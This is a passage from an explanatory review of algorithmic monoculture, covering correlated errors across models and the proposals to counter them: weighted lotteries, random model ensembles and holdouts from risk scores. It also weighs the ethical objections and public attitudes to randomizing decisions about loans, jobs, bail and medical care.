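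Toups and colleagues chose independence as their baseline because difficulty depends on who is judging. A recording that is hard for three speech systems may be easy for a person. They calculated that for variation in difficulty to explain the results, about a quarter of cases would need error rates around 3.5 times the average, which they consider extreme. They also point out that someone whom every system fails has no other system to turn to, whatever the cause.

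Their medical test has the advantage that biopsies had established the right answers. Two well-known models and two dermatologists had each judged whether the skin growths in 656 photographs were malignant. The two models were wrong about the same photographs more often than would be expected if their errors were independent. So were the two dermatologists, and their excess was larger. Human judgements are therefore not always more varied than those of models, although the comparison with invented résumés might suggest that they are. However, two dermatologists are too few to represent the profession.

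Difficulty explains part of the result. The models failed together about as often as independence would predict on photographs that both dermatologists judged correctly, but they still shared more failures than expected on those that both dermatologists got wrong. The models' rate of joint failure also varied with skin tone, at 8.2 percentage points above the baseline for the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it for the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. After one model's misdiagnosis, a second model's opinion would thus help a patient with dark skin less than a patient with light skin. The study used stored photographs, so it doesn't show how often both models would fail a patient who goes from one clinic to another.

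### Freight, finance and credit

The pymetrics data and the tests of language models record decisions at one point in time. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulated a market over 30 days. Each day, 50 shippers run by language models chose among 20 carriers. Each carrier had limited capacity and raised its price when demand exceeded that capacity.

On the first day, between 14 and 37 of the 50 shippers had the same first choice of carrier, depending on the run. In a market with the same set of carriers, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same favourite. This agreement may have been reasonable, since in one run the favourite was the cheapest of the established carriers with high reliability. Many human shippers might have picked it too, but the simulation had no human group for comparison.

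The three most popular carriers began with 79% of first choices. Their share fell over the first week and settled at about 42%, compared with the 18% expected if shippers had chosen at random. Capacity limits caused most of the fall, because shippers that the favourite carrier turned away had to use others. Rising prices sped up the fall, but the average price nearly doubled over the month. A mixture of the three companies' models had no clear effect on concentration, though with only five runs the researchers could have missed a modest one.

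The number of carriers each shipper saw mattered more, at least for some models. When OpenAI's model chose from a random list of ten or fewer, the top three carriers ended with 26 to 31% of first choices, compared with 43% when it chose from all twenty. With Anthropic's model, the top three's share stayed between 25 and 31% whatever the length of the list. Models that favour the same carrier on the first day can therefore differ in how strongly they concentrate demand later.

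Hiring has a similar capacity limit, but screening does not. A screening model can reject the same applicant for any number of firms, and nothing in the market limits these rejections the way a full carrier does.

In finance, the evidence is mostly a warning rather than a measurement of how much correlation AI has added. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, warned in a 2024 report that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated. It also noted that authorities lack good data on how financial firms use AI, which is a reason to collect it. Markets moved together before AI because traders respond to the same news, so a measurement would have to separate the effect of shared news from the effect of AI.

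There seems to be no study of consumer lending comparable to the one on pymetrics. Many American lenders use FICO scores, so their refusals are very likely correlated. Some of those shared refusals must be correct, since a person who can't repay one lender probably can't repay another. To measure the correlation, researchers would need to follow the same applicants from lender to lender and see the refusals as well as the loans. To find out how much of it is shared error, they would also need to know whether the people every lender refused would have repaid. Lenders' ordinary records don't include that information, but lenders could collect it by approving some applicants at random.

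## Lotteries and random model choice as a remedy for correlated decisions

The case for using lotteries to make institutions' decisions less alike depends partly on how many of their shared refusals are mistakes. It also depends on what institutions owe the people they refuse, even those they refuse for good reasons.

### Claims and chances

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) base their case on the philosopher John Broome's 1990 account of fairness. In Broome's sense, a person has a claim to something when others owe it to them as a matter of fairness. Need, merit and desert can all create claims. Some claims exist only once there is something to hand out. For example, the best candidate for a job has no claim on a company without a vacancy.

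Suppose two patients need the one available kidney and are alike in every relevant way, including how long they have waited. A hospital that cares only about total benefit can give the kidney to either patient and owes the other nothing. Broome thinks the other patient still has an unmet claim. The hospital can't satisfy both claims, but it can give both patients an equal chance, which he calls a "surrogate satisfaction". He also argues that if equal claims call for equal chances, it is implausible that a patient with a very slightly weaker claim should have no chance. He concludes that the hospital should hold a weighted lottery, in which everyone with a claim has some chance and people with stronger claims have a better one.

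Jain and colleagues add that a score only estimates the strength of a claim, and that people with identical records often turn out differently. In a census data set that researchers use to test income predictions, the recorded features of 95% of people occur among both high and low earners. An institution that always picks the top scores therefore lets small, uncertain differences determine who is chosen.

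Brad Hooker, another philosopher, objects with a case in which one claim is much stronger than the other. Without a medicine, one patient will die and another will only lose a finger. Hooker argues that if a weighted lottery gave the medicine to the second patient, it would be very unfair to the first. Jain and colleagues accept the point and suggest leaving very strong and very weak claims out of the draw. But this weakens Broome's further step, because someone whose claim is slightly too weak for the draw has no chance, while someone with an almost identical claim just inside it has a real one.

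Hedden and Raghavan doubt that unequal claims call for unequal chances. Job applicants differ in merit, so their claims are unequal, and Broome gives no argument for unequal chances beyond finding the alternative implausible. Perhaps fairness requires giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. The two sides have different intuitions about near-ties, and the uncertainty of scores only partly settles the disagreement. If a model can't reliably tell two applicants apart, their claims may well be equal. But the one with the higher score is still slightly more likely to be the better candidate, so an employer who cares only about merit has no reason to choose between them at random.

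Hedden and Raghavan argue that even if Broome is right, spreading chances around is not always fairer. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the first one the job for certain is closer to those chances than tossing a coin. This is a good objection to relying on polyculture, where nobody chooses the odds. It is weaker against a weighted lottery, because the designer can set the odds at 90 and 10, to the extent that anyone knows how strong the candidates' claims are.

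### Refusal by everyone

Broome's argument would apply to a single employer with one vacancy. Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, two critics of monoculture whom Hedden and Raghavan discuss, object to what happens across a whole sector. They think one employer's arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. An employer that rejects every CV in a particular typeface is foolish, but it does not wrong applicants, because it does not owe them an efficient search. It would wrong them if, for example, it discriminated by race or broke a promise about how it would choose.

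If every employer in the sector uses the typeface rule, the same people lose access to a large part of working life. That harm is serious enough to need a justification, and the rule has none. Even an accurate rule may not be sufficiently justified, since its only justification is that it serves the employers' interests. Creel and Hellman conclude that the remedy should make decisions less uniform, whether or not those decisions are arbitrary. Randomness can do this without anyone identifying which rejections were mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan note that Creel and Hellman would object even if the excluded people had no race, gender or other social group in common.

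Hedden and Raghavan's reply that a fixed number of jobs leaves the same number of people without one also applies to lotteries. A lottery for jobs mostly changes who goes without. That still matters if the same people would otherwise go without every time, and Jain and colleagues point out that an early success often strengthens a person's next application. In their analysis, lotteries reduce the share of people who are never chosen if the boost from success is large enough. Hedden and Raghavan observe that success can also weaken a person's next claim. Someone who has just received food aid needs it less, so an agency that always serves the neediest people will not keep serving the same ones. With jobs, though, experience usually makes an applicant look better.

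### Drawing a model

*On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* describes what is now called a random classifier ensemble. The institution trains several good models that differ from each other and assigns each a probability. For each application, it draws a model according to these probabilities and uses that model's decision. An applicant's chance of success is the total probability of the models that would accept them. The ensemble's expected accuracy is the probability-weighted average of its models' accuracies, so if the models are equally accurate, drawing one at random does not lower expected accuracy.

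Suppose a vendor has five equally accurate models and ten client employers, and an applicant would pass four of the models. If the vendor randomly picks one model for all its clients, she has a 20% chance of being rejected by all ten. If each client instead picks a model at random, independently, for each application, that chance falls to about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). For an applicant who would pass only one of the five models, the chance of passing at least one employer's screening rises from 20% to 89%. An applicant who fails all five models is rejected by every employer under either method.

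An ensemble therefore helps only people about whom its models disagree. In one of the paper's examples, two models each accept half the men and half the women. They accept the same men but opposite halves of the women. If a coin toss decides which model is used, every woman has a 50% chance of acceptance, while half the men are always accepted and the other half always refused. An auditor who compared acceptance rates for men and women would see no difference.

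The paper also suggests that ensembles are harder to game, because an applicant who wants a high chance of success has to learn about the whole set of models and satisfy most of them.

### Drawing people

In a full weighted lottery, the institution fills one place at a time. In each round, a person's chance is their claim divided by the total of the claims still in the draw. Suppose three applicants with claims of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 compete for two places. Their chances in the first round are 60%, 30% and 10%. If the first applicant wins, the other two have chances of 75% and 25% in the second round. Over both rounds, the applicants' chances of a place are about 92%, 78% and 29%. The first applicant's claim is six times as strong as the third's, but her overall chance is only about three times as high, because she can't win twice.

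Full lotteries produce much worse outcomes than selecting the strongest claims when claims vary widely. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 250 places on a training course, and each person's claim is their chance of completing it. If these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 87.5% of the top 250 would complete the course, compared with about 65% of people chosen by a full weighted lottery and 50% of people chosen purely at random.

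A partial lottery gives some of the places to the people with the strongest claims and allocates the rest by a draw among people near the cut-off. In one version Jain and colleagues tested, the 125 strongest applicants in this example would get places automatically, and the next 250 would enter a weighted draw for the other 125. About 85% of those chosen would complete the course, less than 3 percentage points below the best possible result. This version also avoids the outcome Hooker describes, because nobody with a very weak claim can displace someone with a very strong one. But the person ranked 375th would have about a 44% chance of a place, and the person ranked 376th would have none.

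Jain and colleagues simulated several institutions that each ran its own lottery, using slightly different estimates of the same people's claims. With places for a quarter of applicants and mostly middling claims, a partial lottery that lowered expected utility (the share of those chosen who succeed) by 2% cut the systemic exclusion rate by over 20% when there were more than two institutions. The benefit varied with the spread of claims and the number of places, and the loss of utility rose disproportionately as the lotteries grew larger.

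The 20% is the largest reduction they found at that cost, and not every partial lottery can match it. In the training example, 625 people never enter the draw. If many courses ranked people the same way, this lottery could lower the exclusion rate from 75% to 62.5% at most, a reduction of one sixth. To lower it further, the courses would have to let people with weaker claims into the draw. A lottery near the cut-off does not help a capable person whom every model ranks near the bottom.

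### Letting disagreement set the odds

A model can be less certain about people far from the cut-off than about people near it. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a lottery based on disagreement between models. They trained 11 versions of a model, each on a random half of the training data. Anyone whom all 11 versions ranked among the top candidates got a place. Anyone whom only some versions ranked that high entered a draw for the remaining places. Each person's weight in the draw was proportional to the number of versions that ranked them that high, so someone chosen by eight versions had twice the weight of someone chosen by four.

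They tested this on Swiss records from 2003, using 78,294 unemployed people who had not received help such as job-search support or training. Of these, 44% remained out of work for at least a year. The task was to pick the quarter most likely to do so, as if filling places on a programme. The table gives the share of those picked who remained out of work for at least a year. For comparison, the researchers ran lotteries near the cut-off with the same number of places and the same number of people.

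| Type of model | Places drawn by lot | People in the draw | Top scores only | Draw by disagreement | Draw near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 6.8% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 15.0% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 39.0% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

Even without a lottery, more than a third of the people with top scores found work within a year. With the random forest, which combines many decision trees, the draw by disagreement led to a loss of only 0.2 percentage points, although it decided nearly a third of the places. The draw near the cut-off led to a loss of 0.6 points. Single decision trees change a great deal when the training data change, so many more places went into the draw and the losses were larger.

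Part of the advantage probably comes from the weights. People near a cut-off have similar scores, so a draw weighted by score gives them almost equal odds. The share of versions that would select a person can range from one in 11 to ten in 11, so a draw weighted by that share stays closer to the ranking. Using 11 versions also provides more information than a single score.

The researchers used another lottery for people who resemble few others in the training data, since a model has little basis for scoring them. A statistical test marked about 20% of people as unusual. The agency took the places that would have gone to unusual people with high scores and gave all the unusual people an equal chance at them. This can help someone whom every model ranks low. But only 1 to 3% of the places were in the draw, so each unusual person had roughly a 1 to 4% chance of getting one. The lottery also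 lowered precision by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, more than a comparable lottery near the cut-off did.

Under this design, unusual people with high scores lose a guaranteed place and get a small chance of one instead. By contrast, the exploring model in the hiring study raised the scores of unusual applicants because its predictions for them were uncertain. An agency that wanted to protect unusual people could let those with high scores keep their places and hold a lottery among the rest for a few extra places.

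Jain and colleagues do not recommend lotteries for every decision. They consider it unfair to randomize criminal verdicts, because a court should judge each defendant on the evidence, not in comparison with other defendants. Lending is less clear-cut. If a lender has enough money for every applicant it expects will repay, applicants are not competing for a fixed number of loans, so an argument about sharing scarce goods gives the lender little reason to hold a lottery.

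### Mistakes that a lottery repeats

Independent draws do not correct a faulty model. Suppose ten lenders each give the members of some group an independent 5% chance of a loan. As in the earlier example, about 40% of the group get at least one offer. If the lenders' shared model underrates the group and each chance should have been 25%, about 94% should have got an offer.

Different models can help more if their errors differ. If five of the ten lenders used a model without this fault, about 82% of the group would get at least one offer. If they used different models that all underrated the group equally, the figure would stay at 40%.

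Vendors often have only one data set for building different models. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask when one data set can yield several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. The answer depends on whether the errors come from the data or from random choices made in training, such as a model's starting values. A number called the seed fixes those choices.

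Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a qualified but unusual group, and a vendor trains its models on 1,000 records. There is a 37% chance that none of the records comes from that group. If none does, the models have no evidence to distinguish its members from unqualified applicants, and retraining on the same records won't help. The vendor would need about 4,600 records to cut the chance of missing the group to 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method avoids this need for more data. The 11 versions of each Swiss model drew on the same records, so they would share any such gap.

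If the errors come mainly from the seed, retraining on the same data can work. The researchers consider training methods whose prediction for a given person rarely changes when the data change but the seed stays the same. Let ρ be the probability that it does change, and let q be the probability that a single model is wrong about the person. For a share of at least 1 − √ρ of possible data sets, the chance that k models with fresh seeds are all wrong is at most

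(2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

If q is 10% and ρ is 1%, then for at least 90% of possible data sets, five models are all wrong at most 0.24% of the time. The method is stable, so the data hardly affect its answer and its errors come mostly from the seed. The models therefore vary with the seed, and a new one gives the person another chance at a correct decision.

Such stability takes a lot of data, and the researchers think training each model on separate data usually takes fewer resources. If each of five models has its own full-sized data set and is wrong about a person 10% of the time, all five are wrong about that person only 0.001% of the time (0.1⁵).

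A vendor that can't collect more data could split its existing data and train a separate model on each part. Each model would be less accurate than one trained on all the data, but the researchers show that the chance of two models both being wrong can still be lower than the single model's guaranteed error rate. This result assumes that the labels are correct and that the type of model used could classify everyone perfectly. Neither is likely in hiring or lending. If past managers unfairly gave some workers poor ratings, each part of the data will contain the same unfairness.

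### Whether institutions diversify unprompted

Firms have their own reason not to all interview the same people, since only one firm can hire each person. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) studies firms that see the same scores but choose interviewees independently. In the model, an applicant's score is their chance of passing an interview, and an applicant with several offers picks one at random.

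Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two firms can each interview 20% of applicants, and anyone who passes one firm's interview would pass the other's. If both firms interview the top 20%, nine in ten of these applicants pass and the firms together hire 18% of all applicants. If they divide the top 40% between them, eight in ten pass and the firms hire 32%. Neither firm would then gain by changing its choices, because it has at least a 60% chance of hiring each applicant on its own list and would have at most a 50% chance of hiring one whom the other firm also interviews.

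Baek and colleagues prove that when interview slots are scarce, firms' strategic choices come close to the best total a central planner could achieve. These choices can multiply the number of hires by a factor approaching the number of firms, compared with every firm interviewing the top scorers. A firm's best strategy might be to interview the top tenth of applicants, skip the next tenth because rivals will pursue them, and interview the tenth after that.

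Firms need to know how many rivals are interviewing each kind of applicant, but the researchers show that firms usually can't work this out from their own records. Even choosing the better of two applicant pools could take hundreds of observations. The researchers conclude that the hiring platform would have to tell firms how much competition each applicant attracts, and that without this most firms would probably go back to interviewing the top scorers.

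This kind of diversification also gives fewer applicants a chance than a lottery can. In the two-firm example, the share of applicants without an interview falls from 80% to 60%, but the bottom 60% still have no chance of one. The model assumes that the scores are correct, so strategic firms have no reason to interview those applicants. A lottery can include people whose scores may be wrong, and a firm can run one without knowing anything about its rivals.

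Language models that make decisions for firms may be worse at diversifying than people are. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example of why this matters. Two firms use AI agents to screen the same applicants, and each agent can focus on either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. When the agents focus on different documents, 73% of each firm's hires are highly productive, compared with 69% when both focus on the same one.

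The researchers tested this ability with a game in which 301 people and 16 language models named something from each of 12 categories, such as a city, a colour or a month. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others would earn a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer, or for giving a different one. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

| Players | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
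|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two models, averaged over all pairings | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The language models interpreted the task correctly. Their written reasoning often included a plan to choose something obscure when they had to differ, but copies of the same model tended to choose the same obscure thing. Raising the temperature or assigning different human personas to copies of the same model reduced matches, but people still matched less often. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy lowered the match rate by only 2 percentage points.

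The researchers then asked each model to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one uniformly at random. Two copies of the same model still matched 12% of the time, while truly uniform picks from lists of that length would match only about 2 or 3%. A firm that wants independent decisions should therefore make the draw with an ordinary random number generator instead of asking a language model to choose at random.

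Pairing different models helped a great deal when the goal was to give different answers, which supports using several models. But naming a city is very different from screening applicants, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### More than one way in

A lottery leaves the underlying test unchanged. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) argue for changing the range of tests and opportunities as well. They define algorithmic pluralism as a situation in which no set of algorithms severely limits people's access to opportunity. They build on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision point that people must pass through to reach other opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if it is an absolute bar rather than a mild preference. An algorithm that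 screens applicants for most employers in a sector can be severe in both ways.

Their main illustration is an imaginary society devised by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Warriors receive all its wealth and respect, and a contest at age sixteen decides who becomes one. Warriors' children do better because they are better fed and trained. Even if every child got the same food and training, a child with a gift for writing or crafts would still have no route to a good life, and a potentially good warrior whose strengths the contest doesn't measure would have no other way to prove them. A lottery among those who narrowly failed would help a few of them, but not the child with a gift for writing.

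Fishkin proposes more kinds of valued roles, more paths to each of them and more than one authority deciding who gets in. In hiring, employers would look for different qualities and assess them in different ways. A random classifier ensemble offers less variety, because its models usually predict the same outcome from the same data. *Algorithmic Pluralism* treats a severe bottleneck as a problem even when the test is accurate and relevant to the job, and Creel and Hellman take a similar view of accurate rules.

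Variety also has drawbacks. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm makes the decisions than when many do. Using several tests can also favour people with more time and money. If half of all colleges accepted only one entrance exam and half accepted only another, students with the resources to prepare for both could apply everywhere, while others would have to choose. If every college accepted either exam, each student could prepare for one and still apply everywhere.

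## Ethical objections to randomizing consequential decisions

Whether a random decision harms someone depends on what would have happened to them otherwise. If a lender randomly approves a few applicants it would have refused, they get the loans they asked for, but if it randomly refuses a few it would have approved, they lose loans they should have had by the lender's own standard. Random refusals also don't help a lender learn about repayment, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay.

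This distinction does not hold when the number of places is fixed. In the training-course lottery described earlier, the course still has 250 places, so each person admitted from below the old cut-off displaces someone above it. The organizers could avoid this by paying for a few extra places and drawing lots only for those.

The distinction also uses the existing rule as its baseline. If the rule is wrong about some group, that group's members already miss out on loans they would have repaid, which harms them as much as a random refusal harms anyone else. Random refusals are therefore hardest to defend where the institution has good evidence for its rule.

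### Who bears the risk

Approving a loan at random can hurt the person who gets it. Two thirds of Monedo's randomly approved borrowers fell at least three months behind on their payments, and a default makes later credit harder to get. These borrowers chose to apply, but they may have assumed that approval meant the lender thought they could afford the loan.

An extra interview takes perhaps a day of the applicant's time and some staff time for the employer. Choosing whom to interview is probably the easiest of these decisions to randomize, provided the employer adds interview slots instead of taking them from stronger applicants.

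A hospital that already scores everyone can create a holdout only by taking the score away from some patients. In the pre-eclampsia plan, this would cause about one extra case for every 310 women held out. A hospital service still introducing a score can avoid this. Chislett and colleagues mention a Welsh trial of a score for emergency admissions that used a stepped-wedge design, in which groups start using a tool in random order until all have it. If the service couldn't have reached every clinic at once, randomizing the order doesn't take the score away from anyone.

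Bail is the hardest case. Releasing a random few of the defendants whom a judge would detain helps those defendants but puts possible victims, who have no say in the draw, at risk. Detaining a random few whom the judge would release takes away their liberty and reveals nothing about how they would have behaved if released. The Dane County trial avoided both by randomizing only whether the judge saw a score, although this could still have changed the outcome for some defendants.

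### Objections and replies

An institution that randomizes to learn uses some people for the benefit of others. This is less troubling when the same people also gain. A randomly approved borrower who repays gets the loan and a better credit record. A Scottish patient held out of the SPARRA score this year can benefit from a more accurate score next year. But a woman held out of the ASPRE score may never be pregnant again, so she might bear the risk only for the benefit of other women.

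Consent would answer much of this objection, and it is easy to get for random approvals because the lender has to ask only the applicants it has selected at random. It can tell them that they did not meet its usual standard, that the loan is part of a test, and that they can turn it down. Some will decline, but the lender still learns about the people who would accept such a loan, and those are the people it would be lending to. Some clinical trials also ask for consent after randomization. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* found that the public generally considered this acceptable, though people were less comfortable with it in more emotional situations. The survey's scenarios involved a common food supplement, so people might be warier of a riskier treatment.

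A random draw can also treat two people with identical files differently. Broome's argument for lotteries resolves this objection when there isn't enough for everyone, because equal chances treat equal claims alike. It doesn't justify a hospital holdout, since scores aren't scarce and the hospital could calculate one for every patient at almost no extra cost. The hospital has to justify the inequality by what it expects to learn, and the people left out may not accept that justification. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* describes trials in Kenya and South Africa that chose recipients at random, and reports that some of those left out thought the division was unfair.

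Finally, a person refused by a random draw gets no explanation she can act on. If she had been refused because of her debts, she could correct a wrong figure, or pay off the debts and apply again. Random approvals mostly avoid this problem, because everyone who is still refused also failed the lender's usual test, and the lender can explain how.

The objection is more serious when a lottery turns down people who would otherwise have been chosen. But a ranking can explain a decision less well than it appears to. Jain and colleagues give the example of two patients who need the same kidney and have survival probabilities of 51% and 49%. If these are a model's estimates, the hospital can hardly be confident in telling the second patient that her prospects are worse. An institution that draws lots can at least tell people which scores it treated as tied and what would have improved their odds.

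### Whether a fixed rule is also an experiment

Defenders of randomization often reply that a fixed rule is also an experiment, but one without a control group. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, describe the world outside an experiment as often "just the A condition of an A/B test that was never conducted". One of their examples is Pearson Education, which randomly gave schools one of three versions of its teaching software, two with encouraging messages for students and one without. Critics condemned the test, but students who got no messages attempted more problems. If the company had added the messages for everyone, probably nobody would have complained, even though all students would have received a worse product.

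Governments face a similar incentive. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian agencies found it easier to launch a programme at full scale, despite its uncertain effects, than to introduce it gradually so that researchers could study it.

The reply is convincing when nobody knows which option is better and both are acceptable. A lender that has never lent to people with thin credit files is guessing when it refuses them, and its rule prevents it from finding out whether the guess is wrong. The reply is much weaker when the institution has good evidence. Monedo's model was right about most of the people it refused. A hospital with a well-tested score expects held-out patients to do slightly worse. An institution that randomizes in these cases gives some people the option it believes is worse for them, which a fixed rule doesn't do.

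*Terracotta*, a paper about a tool for classroom experiments, points out that a teacher who tries something new on a whole class exposes pupils to the same risk of inferior teaching as a controlled experiment would. But it acknowledges that people who object when companies enroll them in tests are not simply objecting to research. Comparing randomization with a fixed rule shows that the rule needs a justification too, but it doesn't show that any particular random draw is acceptable.

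### Withholding a score that doctors believe in

Researchers usually justify randomizing patients by equipoise, meaning that the medical community is uncertain which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues argue that this doesn't justify a standing holdout. If a score is known to improve care, there is no equipoise, and if it doesn't improve care, the hospital has no reason to use it. Equipoise could justify a holdout only when the score is new and nobody has yet established whether it works.

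Their justification is that the alternatives are also harmful. Without a holdout, the hospital must either keep a score that becomes less accurate or retrain it on patients whose care it has already influenced. Either way, patients get worse scores, and the harm accumulates across the whole population. Each option violates some ethical principle, so a holdout can't be ruled out just because it violates one. This seems right, but the case for a holdout then depends on how fast the score would otherwise deteriorate, which a hospital may not know.

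Beneficence, the principle of doing good, leads to different conclusions for a doctor and a regulator. A doctor who wants the best for one patient should use an accurate score if there is one, while a regulator responsible for all patients should choose the policy that keeps scores accurate. Holding patients out from scoring largely preserves their autonomy, because they can still get every treatment and decide whether to accept it. But they decide without information the hospital could have given them, and a patient who doesn't know about the holdout may reasonably assume that she has been scored.

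In Britain, a hospital doesn't need patients' consent to use a risk score, and doesn't necessarily need it to train one on their records. Chislett and colleagues think withholding a score may be ethically different, because it is not necessarily in the patient's interest. But asking for consent would probably make the holdout group of patients without scores unrepresentative, so they compare three ways of choosing it.

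| Who is in the holdout | Consent | Risk of bias | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen patients | None | Lowest | No group is more likely to be held out, but patients of the same doctor get different care |
| Everyone in randomly chosen hospitals or areas | None from individuals | Moderate, if the chosen places are unusual | Patients in one place get the same care, but care depends on where they live |
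| Volunteers | Full, and patients can withdraw | High | Groups that volunteer more bear more of the risk, and some patients may feel pressure to agree |

The bias from volunteers is hard to correct. A score that takes age into account can adjust for volunteers being younger than other patients. But if they are also healthier than others of the same age with the same test results, the score will underestimate everyone else's risk, and no one will be able to detect the error from the data.

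Holding out whole hospitals also makes the data less informative. Suppose the holdout consists of 13 hospitals with 1,000 pregnant women each, 2.35% of women develop pre-eclampsia on average, and hospitals' true rates typically differ from this average by half a percentage point. The 13,000 women would then give about as precise an estimate of the overall rate as 6,000 women drawn individually. The loss of precision for a risk score could be larger or smaller, and Chislett and colleagues describe the comparison of sample sizes as an open problem.

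Consent doesn't make every holdout acceptable either. Chislett and colleagues contrast SPARRA with the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it is high. SPARRA's predictions cover the next year, and family doctors treat its score as one consideration among many, so going without it is unlikely to cause immediate harm. A missed sepsis alert could be fatal, and the patients are too ill to give proper consent. They say a holdout for the sepsis model would be "a gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics", with or without consent.

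That verdict assumes that the alerts work. If nobody had shown that they help patients, equipoise could still justify a trial that withheld them from some wards. The problem is harder for a score of proven value, because a missing score often does the most harm in the same decisions where an inaccurate one does. The hospitals that most need a holdout may therefore be the least able to justify one.

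### Public attitudes

Chislett and colleagues warn that holdouts without consent could damage trust in the health system. Surveys of how people react to randomized tests have produced conflicting results.

Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. The director printed it on every doctor's badge, put it on posters in every treatment room, or ran an experiment that randomly assigned patients to one or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants gave the badges 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

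The researchers found the same pattern, usually less strongly, in six of seven non-medical scenarios. For example, 19% of participants objected to each policy for enrolling employees in a retirement plan, while 37% objected to an experiment comparing the policies. Health professionals reacted much like other people. In the four studies where the researchers analysed written comments, 18% of participants who rated an experiment complained about missing consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who rated a policy. Neither the experiment descriptions nor the policy descriptions mentioned consent.

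Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dessert with only one of these ingredients is unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that assigns the two desserts at random is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody objects to experimentation itself. A fair test should therefore compare each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the policy they like less.

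Each of Meyer and colleagues' participants had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues paired ratings from different people to imitate people who had rated both policies. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the experiment scored 3.48 on average and the less-liked policy 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They did not reanalyse the hospital checklist or a scenario about prescribing drugs, but argued that the descriptions of those experiments raised other concerns. For instance, only the description of the experiment made it obvious that the director was withholding a possibly life-saving measure from some patients.

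In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then had 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower on average than the policy each person liked less. Two of those four, on retirement plans and genetic testing, were among the seven in which the reanalysis had found no aversion. Direct ratings from the same people are better evidence than artificial pairs, so some of the aversion seems real. But across the scenarios, 44% of participants ranked the experiment worst of the three options and 37% ranked it best.

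Researchers still dispute how far experiment aversion extends. Nina Mazar and colleagues replicated the result of one of the original studies, but they did not find the aversion reliably in six modified versions and concluded that it does not generalize. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the modified versions changed too much to support that conclusion.

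People's aversion to an experiment clearly depends on its subject. In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 other Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. Between 28% and 57% of participants, depending on the scenario, rated the experiment below both policies it compared. Aversion was lowest for trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because people could see that doctors did not yet know what worked.

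People are more favourable to experiments when asked what should be done. In *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?*, Dur, Non and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,114 people representative of Dutch voters, and a majority approved of experiments on five of six proposed policies. About a third agreed that unequal treatment was a concern, a third disagreed and a third were neutral. Answers about the lack of consent were similar.

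Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, compared moral judgements with choices. Participants considered two ways of encouraging low-income German households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% thought an experiment was the most moral option, but 61% of another group said they would choose one. The experiment was chosen by 72% of a further group, whose choices could determine what happened to 200 real households, and by 67% of 75 policy practitioners. Participants could later be invited to predict the results for money, which may have made the experiment more attractive, but a much higher chance of being invited made no significant difference.

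These studies suggest that many people have moral reservations about experiments but will accept them if they see what can be learned. Briscese and List (2026), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, plan a survey to separate dislike of evaluation from doubts about a study's reliability. None of this work directly measures attitudes to randomized loan or bail decisions, or to withheld risk scores. Most of it compares two policies that people find acceptable, and many people would not find a random refusal acceptable.

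### Why criminal justice is different

Jain and colleagues exclude criminal verdicts from their case for lotteries because they distinguish claims from rights. Patients have competing claims to a scarce kidney, whereas a defendant has a right to a fair verdict that doesn't compete with anyone else's. Since a court can acquit every innocent defendant, it has no excuse for giving any of them only a chance of acquittal.

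This reasoning applies less neatly to bail, where the judge predicts future behaviour instead of establishing guilt. But release isn't normally scarce, so a lottery would still be hard to defend as fair. If a jail were full and the court had to release some of the people it would otherwise hold, those people would have competing claims to release, and the argument for a lottery would be stronger. The court would still have to consider the risk to the public.

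The exclusion applies to lotteries that decide outcomes and doesn't rule out every randomized study in a court. In Dane County, the judge still considered each defendant individually. A study like that one needs its own justification, for example that nobody yet knows whether the score improves decisions.

### Safeguards

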